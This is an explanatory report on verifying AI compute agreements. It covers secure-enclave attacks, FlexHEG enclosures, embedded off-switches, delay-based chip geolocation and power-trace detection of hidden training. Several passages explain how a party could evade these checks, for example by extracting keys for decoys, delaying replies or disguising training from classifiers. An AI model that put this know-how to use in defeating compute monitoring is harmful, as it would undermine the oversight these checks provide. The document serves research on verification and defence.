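The attack is also quick enough to repeat. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that it takes three minutes. To break a strict limit, B would have to divert 1,000 AI chips from a site of 100,000. If each server holds eight chips, that means attacking 125 servers, which would take a little over six hours, not counting preparation. Ansari's point that a state would find it uneconomical to edit thousands of chips one by one applies to laboratory work on the silicon, not to an attack this quick. For now, A's protection is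 that somebody has to open 125 servers, which guards or cameras could notice.

### A second processor in a sealed box

The most ambitious remedy is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, commissioned the three-part study that describes it. The overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposes putting each AI chip and its memory in a sealed enclosure with a small second computer, the "guarantee processor".

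In the strongest version, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, so the processor can record the chip's work without relying on the chip's own counters. It checks the work against a rule on the spot and releases only a signed conclusion, for example that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, so B's data never leaves the box. Because the guarantee processor is small and contains no trade secrets, its designers could publish the whole design for both sides to examine.

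Guarantee processors in different boxes would also encrypt the traffic between them and control which other boxes could read it. This would let them detect how many chips are working together, which a single chip's activity doesn't reveal. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to neighbouring chips would take work equal to about 3% of the chip's computing power. The figure is about 11% for traffic between the chip and its own memory, which is a good reason to keep the memory inside the enclosure, where it needs less protection.

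The enclosure's required strength depends on what it must guarantee. If A only wants to verify what B has done, Petrie and Aarne, like Ansari, think tamper evidence is enough. If B's chips must be unable to break a rule in future, even when B no longer cares who notices, the enclosure has to respond to tampering on its own. It would erase its keys and permanently disable the AI chip before an intruder could reach the guarantee processor.

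Designers can detect an intrusion by embedding a fine conductive mesh in the walls of the box around the chip and monitoring its electrical properties, or by sending radio waves through the box and monitoring the echo. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, odd voltages and sudden changes in temperature. The box might disable the chip by blowing fuses throughout it, sending a damaging surge of voltage through it, or igniting a thin layer of reactive material on its surface. These defenses need a battery to keep them working during shipping and power cuts.

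A physically unclonable function can do part of the job without a battery. It derives a secret key from tiny irregularities in an object, in this case the enclosure's walls. If B cuts the wall, the measurements change and the device can no longer reconstruct its key. But deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, and an intruder might still read the key while the device is using it.

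These techniques come from the small devices that banks and governments use to guard cryptographic keys, which give off little heat. An AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the enclosure must either let air or liquid through or have a wall thin enough to fit between the chip and its cooler. An enclosure that holds many chips is easier to design, but somebody may have to open it when one fails, and an attacker who defeats it gets all the chips at once.

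False alarms would be costly too. If a site had 100,000 boxes and each one destroyed its chip by mistake once in 100 years on average, the site would lose 1,000 chips a year. This is a reason for an agreement that only needs verification to use boxes that record an intrusion or erase their keys instead of destroying the chip.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that if chipmakers built FlexHEG into new chips, those chips would displace the old ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after serious work began. They allow 1 to 4 years to change the designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older chips to become obsolete. Adding FlexHEG to existing servers would be quicker, perhaps by replacing their network cards, but an attacker could more easily separate it from the chips.

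### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of tiny "security blocks" across the AI chip instead of relying on one well-protected security component. Each block would control a small operation that the chip can't do without, such as an addition or the routing of data.

Every block holds an allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, such as a regulator or a group of states. The authoriser signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature and adds to its allowance. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip, and any computation gives wrong results. The chip therefore stops working if it receives no new licences. This matters because nobody can reliably send an "off"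 command to a stolen chip in a shielded room.

The blocks store only the authoriser's public key, so the main design has no secret for an attacker to extract. That removes the weakness that TEE.fail exploited. Petrie calculates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

The security comes from repetition. To use a chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. If each edit succeeds with probability *s*, and the attacker has to make *k* of them, the chip survives with probability

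*s*^*k*

If an attack requires 5,000 edits to a chip and each edit succeeds 99.9% of the time, fewer than 1 chip in 100 survives. At 99.99%, about 61 in 100 do. The protection is therefore very strong against a good laboratory but much weaker against a nearly perfect one, and nobody has measured which success rate is realistic for a modern AI chip.

The formula also assumes that the attacker has to beat each block separately. Anyone who steals the authoriser's signing key can license every block on every chip, and a design error shared by all the blocks would let an attacker unlock them all at once. Petrie suggests splitting control of the key among several parties and mixing blocks of different designs, including some that use no cryptography. He designed the system mainly against a secret, non-state project that has a budget of $1 billion and wants at least 10,000 chips, so it could spend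 up to $100,000 per chip. He treats an attack by a state as the harder, "ambitious" case.

A can't tell from an off-switch alone what B's chips are computing, because a chip with a valid licence could train a model or serve one. Petrie mentions licences for particular workloads and signed logs from the blocks as future work. Until someone develops them, the blocks could enforce a total cap on use, or a shutdown after a violation, but A could not use them to check a promise to run only inference.

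Petrie had earlier proposed a cheaper licensing scheme in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024). It would put the licence check in the chip's firmware and use security features that the H100 already has, according to public documents. He thought it could be ready within a year, but a skilled attacker would have only one check to defeat on each chip.

The table compares the four approaches. FlexHEG's cost figures are what Petrie and Aarne think buyers would tolerate, because nobody has built a full system to measure.

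| Approach | What it protects | Single points of failure | Overhead | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's TEEs | Secrecy of the work; record of the software loaded | Chip's secret key; firmware | Encryption can slow some work | On sale, but makers exclude physical attacks |
| Firmware licences | Permission to run | Firmware check; authoriser's key | No new hardware | Proposal for existing chips |
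| FlexHEG | Signed claims about the work; optional enforcement | Guarantee processor; enclosure | Target of 1–2% of cost, or up to 20% with strong political support | Some components exist; no complete high-security system |
| Embedded off-switches | Permission to run | Authoriser's key; any flaw common to all blocks | About 0.5% of the chip's area | Paper design |

Ansari similarly finds an enclosed processor easier to harden than scattered blocks, which no single boundary protects, but notes that an attacker has to defeat only that processor. He thinks the counters already in AI chips would be the cheapest to adapt but the weakest against an adversary, because their makers intended them for debugging and software can reach them. He would use the counters for domestic regulation of cooperative firms, and enclosed processors where the stakes are higher.

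### What an enclosure would have to withstand

O'Gara and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, call a measure "tamper-proof" only if no relevant party could tamper with it within its abilities and budget. In an agreement between major powers, those parties include the powers' intelligence services. Certifiers must therefore specify which attackers a device has to stop before they can call it tamper-proof.

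Besides a strong box, they require that the sensors have power at all times, including during transport, and that the batteries be protected against removal. The device must leak no secrets through its power draw or electromagnetic emissions. Its parts should authenticate one another and not work in new combinations, since an attacker might take the machine apart and reassemble it without touching the chip. The device should also have several defences that monitor each other, so that an attacker can't study and defeat them one at a time.

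One proposal would base testing on FIPS 140, the US government standard for equipment that protects cryptographic keys. It would extend the two strictest of the standard's four levels to cover side channels and the heat, speed and packaging of AI chips. Regular audits would check that the hardware still complied. Existing defences need this testing because much of the research behind them concerns smart cards and other low-power devices.

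The record of certified equipment is mixed. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest FIPS rating, from IBM and Private Machines, and no public report of anyone breaking them. Researchers did break an older IBM device. Few details of the current devices are public, which may partly explain why no break is known. One expert told Baker and colleagues that whenever security researchers had obtained a device of this general kind, they had broken it. Certification can therefore help weed out poor designs, but it can't show that a device would withstand an attack by a national laboratory.

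### Whether to rely on the chip at all

Petrie and colleagues are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but they say that early versions may have to compromise on security and that a very high standard of physical protection could take several years. In their overview, they call for enclosures that resist even highly motivated states, but in the technical report Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available now. They are therefore confident that something useful can be built, but it is much less clear whether they are confident in a device that A could rely on for its security.

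Baker and colleagues argue that when one chip both does the work and verifies it, any improvement in security may require changes to the whole chip or its supply chain. Those changes delay a product that sells on speed, and one of their interviewees called it "very difficult" to persuade hardware companies to accept this tradeoff. Baker and colleagues prefer to explore separate verification equipment, which engineers could design for security alone. Cankaya and colleagues go further with a gateway for data-centre traffic that is designed not to need a processor both sides trust.

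*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) is the organisers' summary of a May 2026 workshop attended by more than 100 researchers and engineers. It similarly concludes that methods relying mainly on attestation, meaning signed statements from inside the adversary's own data centre, are probably insufficient by themselves against states. Measurements from outside the chip should be harder to manipulate in some ways, according to the summary. It also says that current TEEs are mostly unsuitable for large-scale work on the biggest models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory.

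The two camps hardly disagree about today's hardware. Petrie and Aarne themselves say that TEE-based records are probably not secure against a sophisticated party with unrestricted physical access, and suggest backing them up with tamper evidence, intelligence agencies and additional sensors. The autumn 2025 attacks support that judgment. The camps disagree about whether to spend the next several years trying to make a chip that rivals can trust or working on equipment that makes such trust unnecessary.

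The best argument for putting security hardware inside the chip is that only something close to the computation can give a detailed answer about it without revealing B's secrets. Outside sensors detect less. However, the enclosure that protects the hardware is both the hardest part to build and the hardest to examine. Mathematicians can prove that a small processor's logic is correct, but no comparable method exists for an enclosure. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, with the device locking if their outputs differed. The blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around both processors, or put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

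### A test that could settle it

The most important missing figure is how much it would cost a state to defeat each additional device once it had learned how. Petrie and Aarne say this is difficult to estimate, and a FIPS-style certificate wouldn't provide the figure. A red team could, but it would need the equipment of a national semiconductor laboratory, the complete design documents, plenty of devices to practise on, and many months.

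The devices should be finished products, chosen at random and running at full operating temperature in ordinary racks. Aarne and Petrie propose something similar for the production stage: independent researchers would attack randomly selected units, and testers would tamper with some units to confirm that they disable themselves. To settle the dispute, the organisers would also have to record how many units the team ruined before its first success, and how much time and money each later success took. Inspectors should then try to tell opened units from untouched ones in an unlabelled mixture.

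A could compare the result with the cost of obtaining and hiding one undeclared chip. Once defeating an enclosure costs more than that, strengthening it further would gain A little. If defeating it costs only a few hundred dollars and inspectors can't tell opened units from intact ones, A should treat attestation as supporting evidence only. The number of units tested also matters. If the inspectors correctly identify 30 opened units out of 30, A can be 95% confident only that they would miss fewer than about one in ten. To bring that down to one in a hundred, they would have to identify about 300 without a mistake.

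A successful attack would be much more informative than a failed one, because a state may have methods that it won't reveal in a test. B's experts might take part, find a way in and report that they had failed. A would therefore have to get its own best laboratory to attack the enclosures that B will use, and B would have to do the same with A's.

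## Can a chip's reported location be faked?

A chip's location is easier to check than its work, partly because B can't make a signal travel faster than light, even if it can alter the chip's firmware. The check still depends on the chip's key staying secret, and on what A does when a chip doesn't answer. Researchers have developed location checks mainly to catch smugglers who evade US export controls, and a state would be harder to catch.

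### What a delay proves

A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the server stops the clock. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 in each direction, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. (The limit of 1,500 kilometres given earlier for the same delay uses the speed of light in a vacuum. Radio signals travel through air at nearly that speed, so A should use the larger figure if B might build a private radio link.)

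Suppose a firm in southern Malaysia buys a chip, and a server in Singapore receives the chip's reply 2 milliseconds after sending it a message. The chip must then be within 200 kilometres of the server if the signals travelled by fibre, or within 300 if they travelled by radio. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre or 17 by radio.

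An operator can't shorten the delay, because the chip can't sign the random number before it arrives, but can lengthen it by holding the reply back. A reply after 30 milliseconds puts the chip within 3,000 kilometres, an area that includes both the Malaysian site and Shenzhen. A slow reply therefore leaves open whether the chip has moved. As O'Gara and colleagues point out, indirect routes and network congestion also slow replies that the operator isn't holding back.

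A verifier can check a chip's location by timing its replies to several servers. Each reply time sets a maximum distance from that server, so the chip must be where the resulting circles overlap. Added delay makes the circles larger, but the chip's true location always stays inside them. The verifier loses this protection if it instead converts each delay into an estimated distance and looks for the best fit. The chip's holder could then add a different delay for each server and shift the estimate towards a false location.

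The size of the circles depends largely on having honest servers nearby. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) timed signals to a rented Nvidia B200 from 169 volunteer-hosted measuring devices around the world. The nearest device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which put the machine within 79 kilometres of it. Together, the measurements placed the machine within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. They discarded the result from one device that reported an impossibly short delay, apparently because its registered location was wrong. For an older V100 chip with fewer devices nearby, they could only place it within 270 kilometres of its declared site. In the B200 test, the reply came from a network port on the host machine and carried no signature from the chip, so strictly speaking the test located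 the host, not the chip.

Delay is still better evidence than the alternatives. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the US think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), judged delay harder to fake than satellite positioning, though less precise. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. An internet address is much weaker evidence. In October 2026, the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips at addresses that appeared to be in China, but warned that the traffic might only pass through China (The Vanguard USA, *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*, 2026).

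### Decoys with stolen keys

The speed of light limits how far away the responding device can be, but only the signature shows that the device is the chip. If B extracts the chip's key, it can copy the key to an ordinary computer at the declared site and move the chip anywhere. The computer will answer every challenge on time, and one computer could answer for thousands of missing chips if B had all their keys.

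Researchers extracted keys of this kind from Intel and AMD processors in the TEE.fail attack. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear whether the keys in current AI chips would withstand physical attacks.

If the key stays inside the chip, a decoy doesn't help. It would have to forward each challenge to the real chip and wait for the answer, and the extra distance would show up as delay.

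### When a chip doesn't answer

B can also avoid the check by blocking the signal or switching the chip off. Chips in storage or transit don't respond to it either, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists shipping and warehousing as the method's main blind spot. Some honest operators may also keep their chips offline for security.

If the chip stops replying, A has no current evidence of where it is. A can't conclude from this that B has moved the chip or that the chip is idle. The last valid reply A received limits where the chip could have been at that time, but B could have moved it an hour later.

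It is normal for a few chips to be silent, but together they could be enough for a forbidden training run. If 1% of the chips at a site of 100,000 are off for repair at any time, 1,000 are silent. At the training speed assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s would reach the strictest proposed limit, 10^24 operations, in about 29 days. If an agreement let chips stay silent for a month without explanation, B could use them for a forbidden training run, then return them and report them repaired. The parties need a deadline by which B must show an inspector any silent chip, and it has to be shorter when many chips are silent at once.

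### Inspectors at the door

An inspector can find a chip that is switched off and check whether a responding chip is at its reported location, but inspections can be staged. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, whom US prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers to stand in for machines already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

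Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of the people they meet, look for altered labels and test that the equipment works. A stronger test would be to have randomly chosen chips sign a new challenge in front of the inspector, which an empty replica couldn't do. A working decoy with a stolen key could still produce a valid signature, so the inspector would also need to confirm that the signature came from the chip in the rack.

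On-site inspections work better unannounced, because an operator who expects a visit has time to bring chips back or prepare replicas, but surprise also makes them more intrusive. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but invasive and expensive, and suggest reserving them for risky exports or suspicious results. They rate remote video inspections lower, partly because AI can now generate a false video feed.

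They also propose requiring customers to return randomly chosen chips at short notice. A customer who can't access the chips can't comply, and the examiner gets the actual hardware. They rate this method highly effective, though nobody uses it yet for export controls.

### Recognising a chip by its flaws

A stolen key would be less useful if A could identify the chip by something B can't copy. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same model. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) distinguished outwardly identical graphics chips through a web browser, using differences in the speed of their processing units. The paper was about tracking internet users, but the same idea could help A recognise a chip.

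Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose that the verifier measure each chip before its sale. The measuring program starts from a number called a seed, and each seed gives a different fingerprint. Later, a server sends the chip one of the recorded seeds and compares its answer with the record. The server uses a new seed each time, so someone faking a chip's location can't replay an old answer. Alpay and Alpay identify chips by a map of memory delays that stays almost constant. This makes the map easy to recognise, but someone could also record it and send it again.

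Tee and Happel tested 24 rented H200 chips with two seeds, running the program ten times for each chip and seed. They used eight runs as the record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from one run, and every time when they took the better match of two. Happel works at TamperSec, which has a commercial interest in protecting chips from tampering.

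These are good results for a small test, but at an error rate of 1.2%, a single round of checks at a site with 100,000 chips would misidentify about 1,200 of them. Tee and Happel also don't know whether fingerprints stay the same as chips age, are moved or change temperature. Registration could be slow, because each seed needs its own record. Registering enough seeds to use a new one every day for five years, with eight runs of 2.9 seconds per seed, would take nearly 12 hours per chip.

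The running time causes a more serious problem. If B could speed up the 2.9-second program by 1%, it would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to move the chip 2,900 kilometres without its reply arriving late. A can't solve this by measuring distance with a quick signed reply and checking identity with a separate fingerprint, because a decoy with the stolen key could send the signed reply while the distant chip supplied the fingerprint. Fingerprinting therefore looks more useful for an inspector standing beside the chip than for checking location remotely, unless there is a much faster program whose running time B can't reduce.

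### What CSET found about cost

*Tracking AI Chips*, an autumn 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares ways of detecting smuggled chips. It assesses physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which includes signal delay. A method has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. According to Feldgoise's summary in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), only physical inspections and signal delay met all four criteria, and the others all fell short on security. CSET is thus less confident in mail-in inspections than Avellar and Grunewald are in their similar proposal for returning chips.

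The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never detected more chips per dollar than the delay-based method. CSET recommends a delay-based system with a small number of physical inspections, though Feldgoise acknowledges that the delay method has "serious limitations".

Detections per dollar is a sensible measure for a regulator with a small budget. It is less useful against a state that can extract keys, because once that state has defeated a cheap check, repeating it detects nothing. The simulations also can't show how much smuggling the checks would deter, which Feldgoise calls unknowable.

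### Nvidia's software and the back-door dispute

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool for data centre operators. It monitors the condition of their chips and, TRT World reported, can estimate the chips' location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. According to Converge Digest, the program that runs on customers' machines is open source and can't change their settings. Converge Digest also reported that attestation works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

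On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States. The tool will supply evidence for Commerce Department audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, it covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia will also inspect some equipment in person after delivery, but the company hasn't said what happens to customers who don't comply.

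According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese report based on The Register, the tool collects readings that include network delay, signs them with a credential built into the chip and sends them to Nvidia. If the customer's machine measures the delay, the customer might be able to alter the software to report a shorter one. To prevent this, Nvidia's server has to measure the delay itself.

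Chinese regulators worry instead about tracking and remote shutdown functions. In the summer of 2025, they summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip, claiming that US experts had revealed such functions, according to Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. Nvidia's chief security officer denied the claim in a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*.

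A delay check doesn't need a back door or access to a customer's work. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, says the software wouldn't reveal what models a chip trains or what data it processes. But customers can't rule out hidden functions in the chip by reading the open-source program, because it is only part of what runs on the machine.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of location check a condition of exporting advanced AI chips from the United States. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and could choose between software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. "Periodic on-site audits" would count, but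 Rehman, who says she has no legal background, reasonably objects that this wording doesn't require surprise visits.

The committee's version also gives the department a year to write rules requiring reports when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted, including when there is evidence of tampering. The rules would have to allow reasonable time for repairs. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, since the department would have two years to assess them and two more to decide whether to require them.

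In November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already included the act, but the Trump administration hadn't endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to include the act in the final bill. Her sources said the act had changed little in the negotiations. Congress had yet to publish the final text or vote on it.

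In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia's technical staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the staff never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to a request for confirmation.

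Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory supports Foster's account for basic checks on cooperative customers. The checks are still untested against a customer who attacks the hardware.

### When both sides have to accept the check

Under export controls, the United States sets the conditions, and a foreign buyer can accept them or go without the chips. An imperfect check is worthwhile if it makes smuggling more expensive. Under an agreement between A and B, each side has to accept checks on its own chips and trust the evidence from the other side's chips. B will suspect hidden functions in chips from A's firms, and A will suspect that B's firms have copied their chips' keys to decoys.

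The check also has to be more precise than for export control, where knowing a chip's country may be enough. If an agreement limits declared sites, A needs to know which site the chip is in. A circle with a radius of 79 kilometres covers about 19,600 square kilometres, nearly the area of Slovenia, and B could hide another data centre inside it. To place a chip within 1 kilometre by fibre, the whole exchange could take no more than a hundredth of a millisecond, which is probably less time than the chip needs to sign its reply. A would need a faster exchange and a landmark server at the site itself, and B would have to accept that server as inspection equipment.

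If the arrangement is reciprocal, American chips will have to respond to Chinese servers, and US security agencies will have the same worries that China's regulator had about Nvidia. Both governments would find a small published program that only signs random numbers easier to accept than a management tool that also reports how each chip is running.

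## How much can be hidden from sensors outside the chip?

A location check shows that a chip is at its declared site, but not what it is doing there. The chip's own signed statements could reliably show that only if B can't steal the signing key. Sensors outside the chip, such as a power meter on a cable, avoid this problem because they belong to A and their readings don't pass through hardware or software that B controls. A can add such meters to existing data centres, and guards or cameras can watch the meters.

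B can still disguise the work without tampering with the meter, so A needs to know how much forbidden work B could hide even when the reading is genuine.

### Why one power reading fits many workloads

Every operation uses energy, so the total energy that a chip consumes ought to limit how much work it did. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how tight that limit is. They describe a chip's power draw as

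P = r × F + P_0

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P_0 is the overhead, such as leakage and idle draw. If r and P_0 were fixed, A could read P from the meter and work out F.

But r depends on what the chip is calculating, where the data is stored and the chip's voltage, all of which B controls. On an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, an operation on 32-bit numbers used about 13.5 times as much energy as one on 8-bit integers. The values being multiplied changed the energy by a factor of 1.9, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors. Where the data sat in the chip's memory changed it by only 4% in this test. Voltage probably adds a factor of about 1.5, a figure that Kimpson and colleagues took from device physics because they couldn't vary the voltage themselves.

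Suppose a chip draws 200 watts above its overhead. A power meter would give the same reading whether the chip performed 100 trillion operations a second at 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each or 200 trillion at 1 picojoule each.

β (beta) measures this ambiguity. It is the largest hidden computation that A can't rule out from a power trace, as a share of what the chip could have done in the same time using its declared number format. If β is 0.2, the hidden work could be as much as a fifth of that capacity. β can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format than the declared work.

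### Two caps on hidden work

B's hidden work has to fit within both the energy and the time available.

Suppose B declares work that takes up a fraction h of the chip's capacity. A knows only that each declared operation costs between r_lo and r_hi. To avoid accusing an honest operator, A has to accept any total up to the declared work at r_hi plus the highest plausible overhead. B can run the declared work at r_lo, keep the overhead low and spend the difference on hidden operations that cost r_cov each. As a share of capacity, the hidden work can't exceed

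h(r_hi − r_lo)/r_cov + b

The overhead term, b, is the uncertainty in the overhead energy divided by the energy that a full machine's worth of hidden operations would use.

The second cap comes from time. The declared work occupies at least a fraction h of the period, which leaves 1 − h. If the chip runs the hidden work's number format γ (gamma) times as fast as the declared one, the hidden work can't exceed

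γ(1 − h)

β is the smaller of the two caps.

In an example with invented numbers, B declares half the chip's capacity, so h = 0.5. Declared operations cost 0.8 to 1.2 units of energy, hidden ones cost 0.5, the overhead term is 0.05 and γ is 2. The energy cap is 0.5 × 0.4/0.5 + 0.05 = 0.45, and the capacity cap is 2 × 0.5 = 1. β is the smaller of the two caps, 0.45, so A can't rule out hidden work equal to 45% of the chip's capacity.

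Declaring more work gives B more cover for hidden work but leaves less time to do it. The worst case for A is where the two caps are equal, which in this example is at h ≈ 0.70, where β is about 0.61. B chooses how much to declare, so A has to plan for this case.

### What the A100 measurements gave

The calculation assumes that B can't forge the meter reading and that the declared work ran in its declared number format. A power meter can't confirm the second assumption, so A needs separate evidence, such as recomputation.

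Under these assumptions, the worst-case β was 1.16, which occurred when the declared work used a 16-bit format and the hidden work used 8-bit integers. If B declared 42% of the chip's capacity, A could not rule out more hidden work than the chip could do at full capacity in the declared format.

That figure overstates what B could achieve. It combines the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work, and B may not be able to have all three at once. The lowest-energy hidden operations also multiplied zeros, which computes nothing useful. Kimpson and colleagues therefore tested a real schedule. An honest run performed a set amount of declared work on data that took a lot of energy to process. A cheating run performed the same number of declared operations on data that took less energy, and used the energy it saved for hidden work. It hid work equal to 0.41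 of the chip's capacity without exceeding the alarm level. For a verifier who has only the meter and the declared format, the true worst case on this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

More information reduces β. Each row of the table keeps the conditions in the rows above it.

| Added condition | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared number format | 1.16 |
| A reruns the declared work to measure its energy cost, and knows the chip's clock speed | 0.34 |
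| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in the tested parts of a language model | 0.071 |
| The chip was active throughout, so its overhead can't be that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

Rerunning the work helps the most, because A no longer has to guess how much energy a declared operation uses. But it helps only if A knows the clock speed, which is tied to the voltage; otherwise β stays at about 1. No verifier can reliably observe the clock today, although an antenna beside the rack might eventually do it. A's hardware also has to use nearly the same energy per operation as B's. The β of 0.34 assumes a difference of 0.05 picojoules. With a difference of 0.2 picojoules, β would be about 0.54.

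A cannot check the third condition, which is an assumption about B's intentions. The parts of the language model that the team tested used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times as much as the cheapest operations on the chip. If B found useful work that needed less energy per operation, β would rise again. For now, A should therefore assume that a power meter leaves β near 1, and treat 0.059 as a research target.

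Kimpson and colleagues offer no formula for a whole site, but if their results applied to one with 100,000 H100s, we could roughly estimate how quickly the work that A couldn't exclude would reach the proposed limits. Such a site could perform about 10^20 operations a second at its peak. If β were 0.059, that work would reach the strictest proposed limit, 10^24 operations, in two days and 10^25 in 20 days, but 10^27 only after more than five years. If β were 1.16, it would reach even 10^27 in 100 days. Energy accounting could therefore help to enforce a loose limit if the extra checks worked, but it can't enforce a strict one by itself.

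These results all come from A100s in one computing cluster, and the team read the energy from the chip's own counter. A meter on the power cable would also measure power conversion losses and possibly cooling, which would make the overhead less certain and β larger.

### Recognising training by its pattern

Total energy doesn't show how power rises and falls, and that pattern gives some information about the kind of work. During inference, data only passes forward through the model. Training also runs a backward pass, which computes how to change the weights, and then updates them. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text.

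Software can learn to recognise such differences. Ansari cites earlier work in which classifiers used measurements such as power draw and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody in that work was trying to hide anything, and as of April 2026, Ansari knew of no systematic test against deliberate disguise.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran such a test two months later in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They took readings once a second from nine counters built into Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use. Across 1,404 runs on nine chip models, a classifier using these readings distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. The results apply only if someone can stop B from falsifying the counters.

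The researchers then alternated between inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. Over five rounds, they tried 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with inference or making training look like cryptocurrency mining. Once the classifier had learned from examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. When they withheld one family from the classifier's training data and tested it on that family, it caught an average of 95.2% of disguises designed without access to the classifier. The average fell to 92.2% when they included disguises designed by attackers who could study the classifier's inner workings. It caught only 43% to 87% of those attackers' disguises.

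The last range matters most to A because B has a strong incentive to steal or reconstruct A's classifier, test disguises against it and save the best one for the real violation. A won't have examples of that disguise to learn from.

On the other hand, B needs many chips to break a compute limit, and Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several chips at once, because the extra traffic between chips gave the classifier more to detect. Their machines had up to eight chips, so the result may not hold in a cluster of thousands.

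The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of 30-second readings from work that wasn't training. At an honest site with 100,000 chips, that rate would produce about 3,000 false alarms every 30 seconds. A could raise the alarm threshold, but the classifier would then miss more training.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, took measurements outside the chip by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The weight update was especially easy to recognise because the chip draws less power while it waits for its memory.

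The researchers also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. The classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time without having seen examples of that disguise. The fourth, which interleaves inference with small updates that change only a fraction of the model's weights, reduced detection to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looks for the brief dip in power during an update raised detection to at least 98%, but the researchers wrote the rule after seeing this disguise, so the result is weaker evidence of how well they would detect a new one.

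### Checking for the declared work instead

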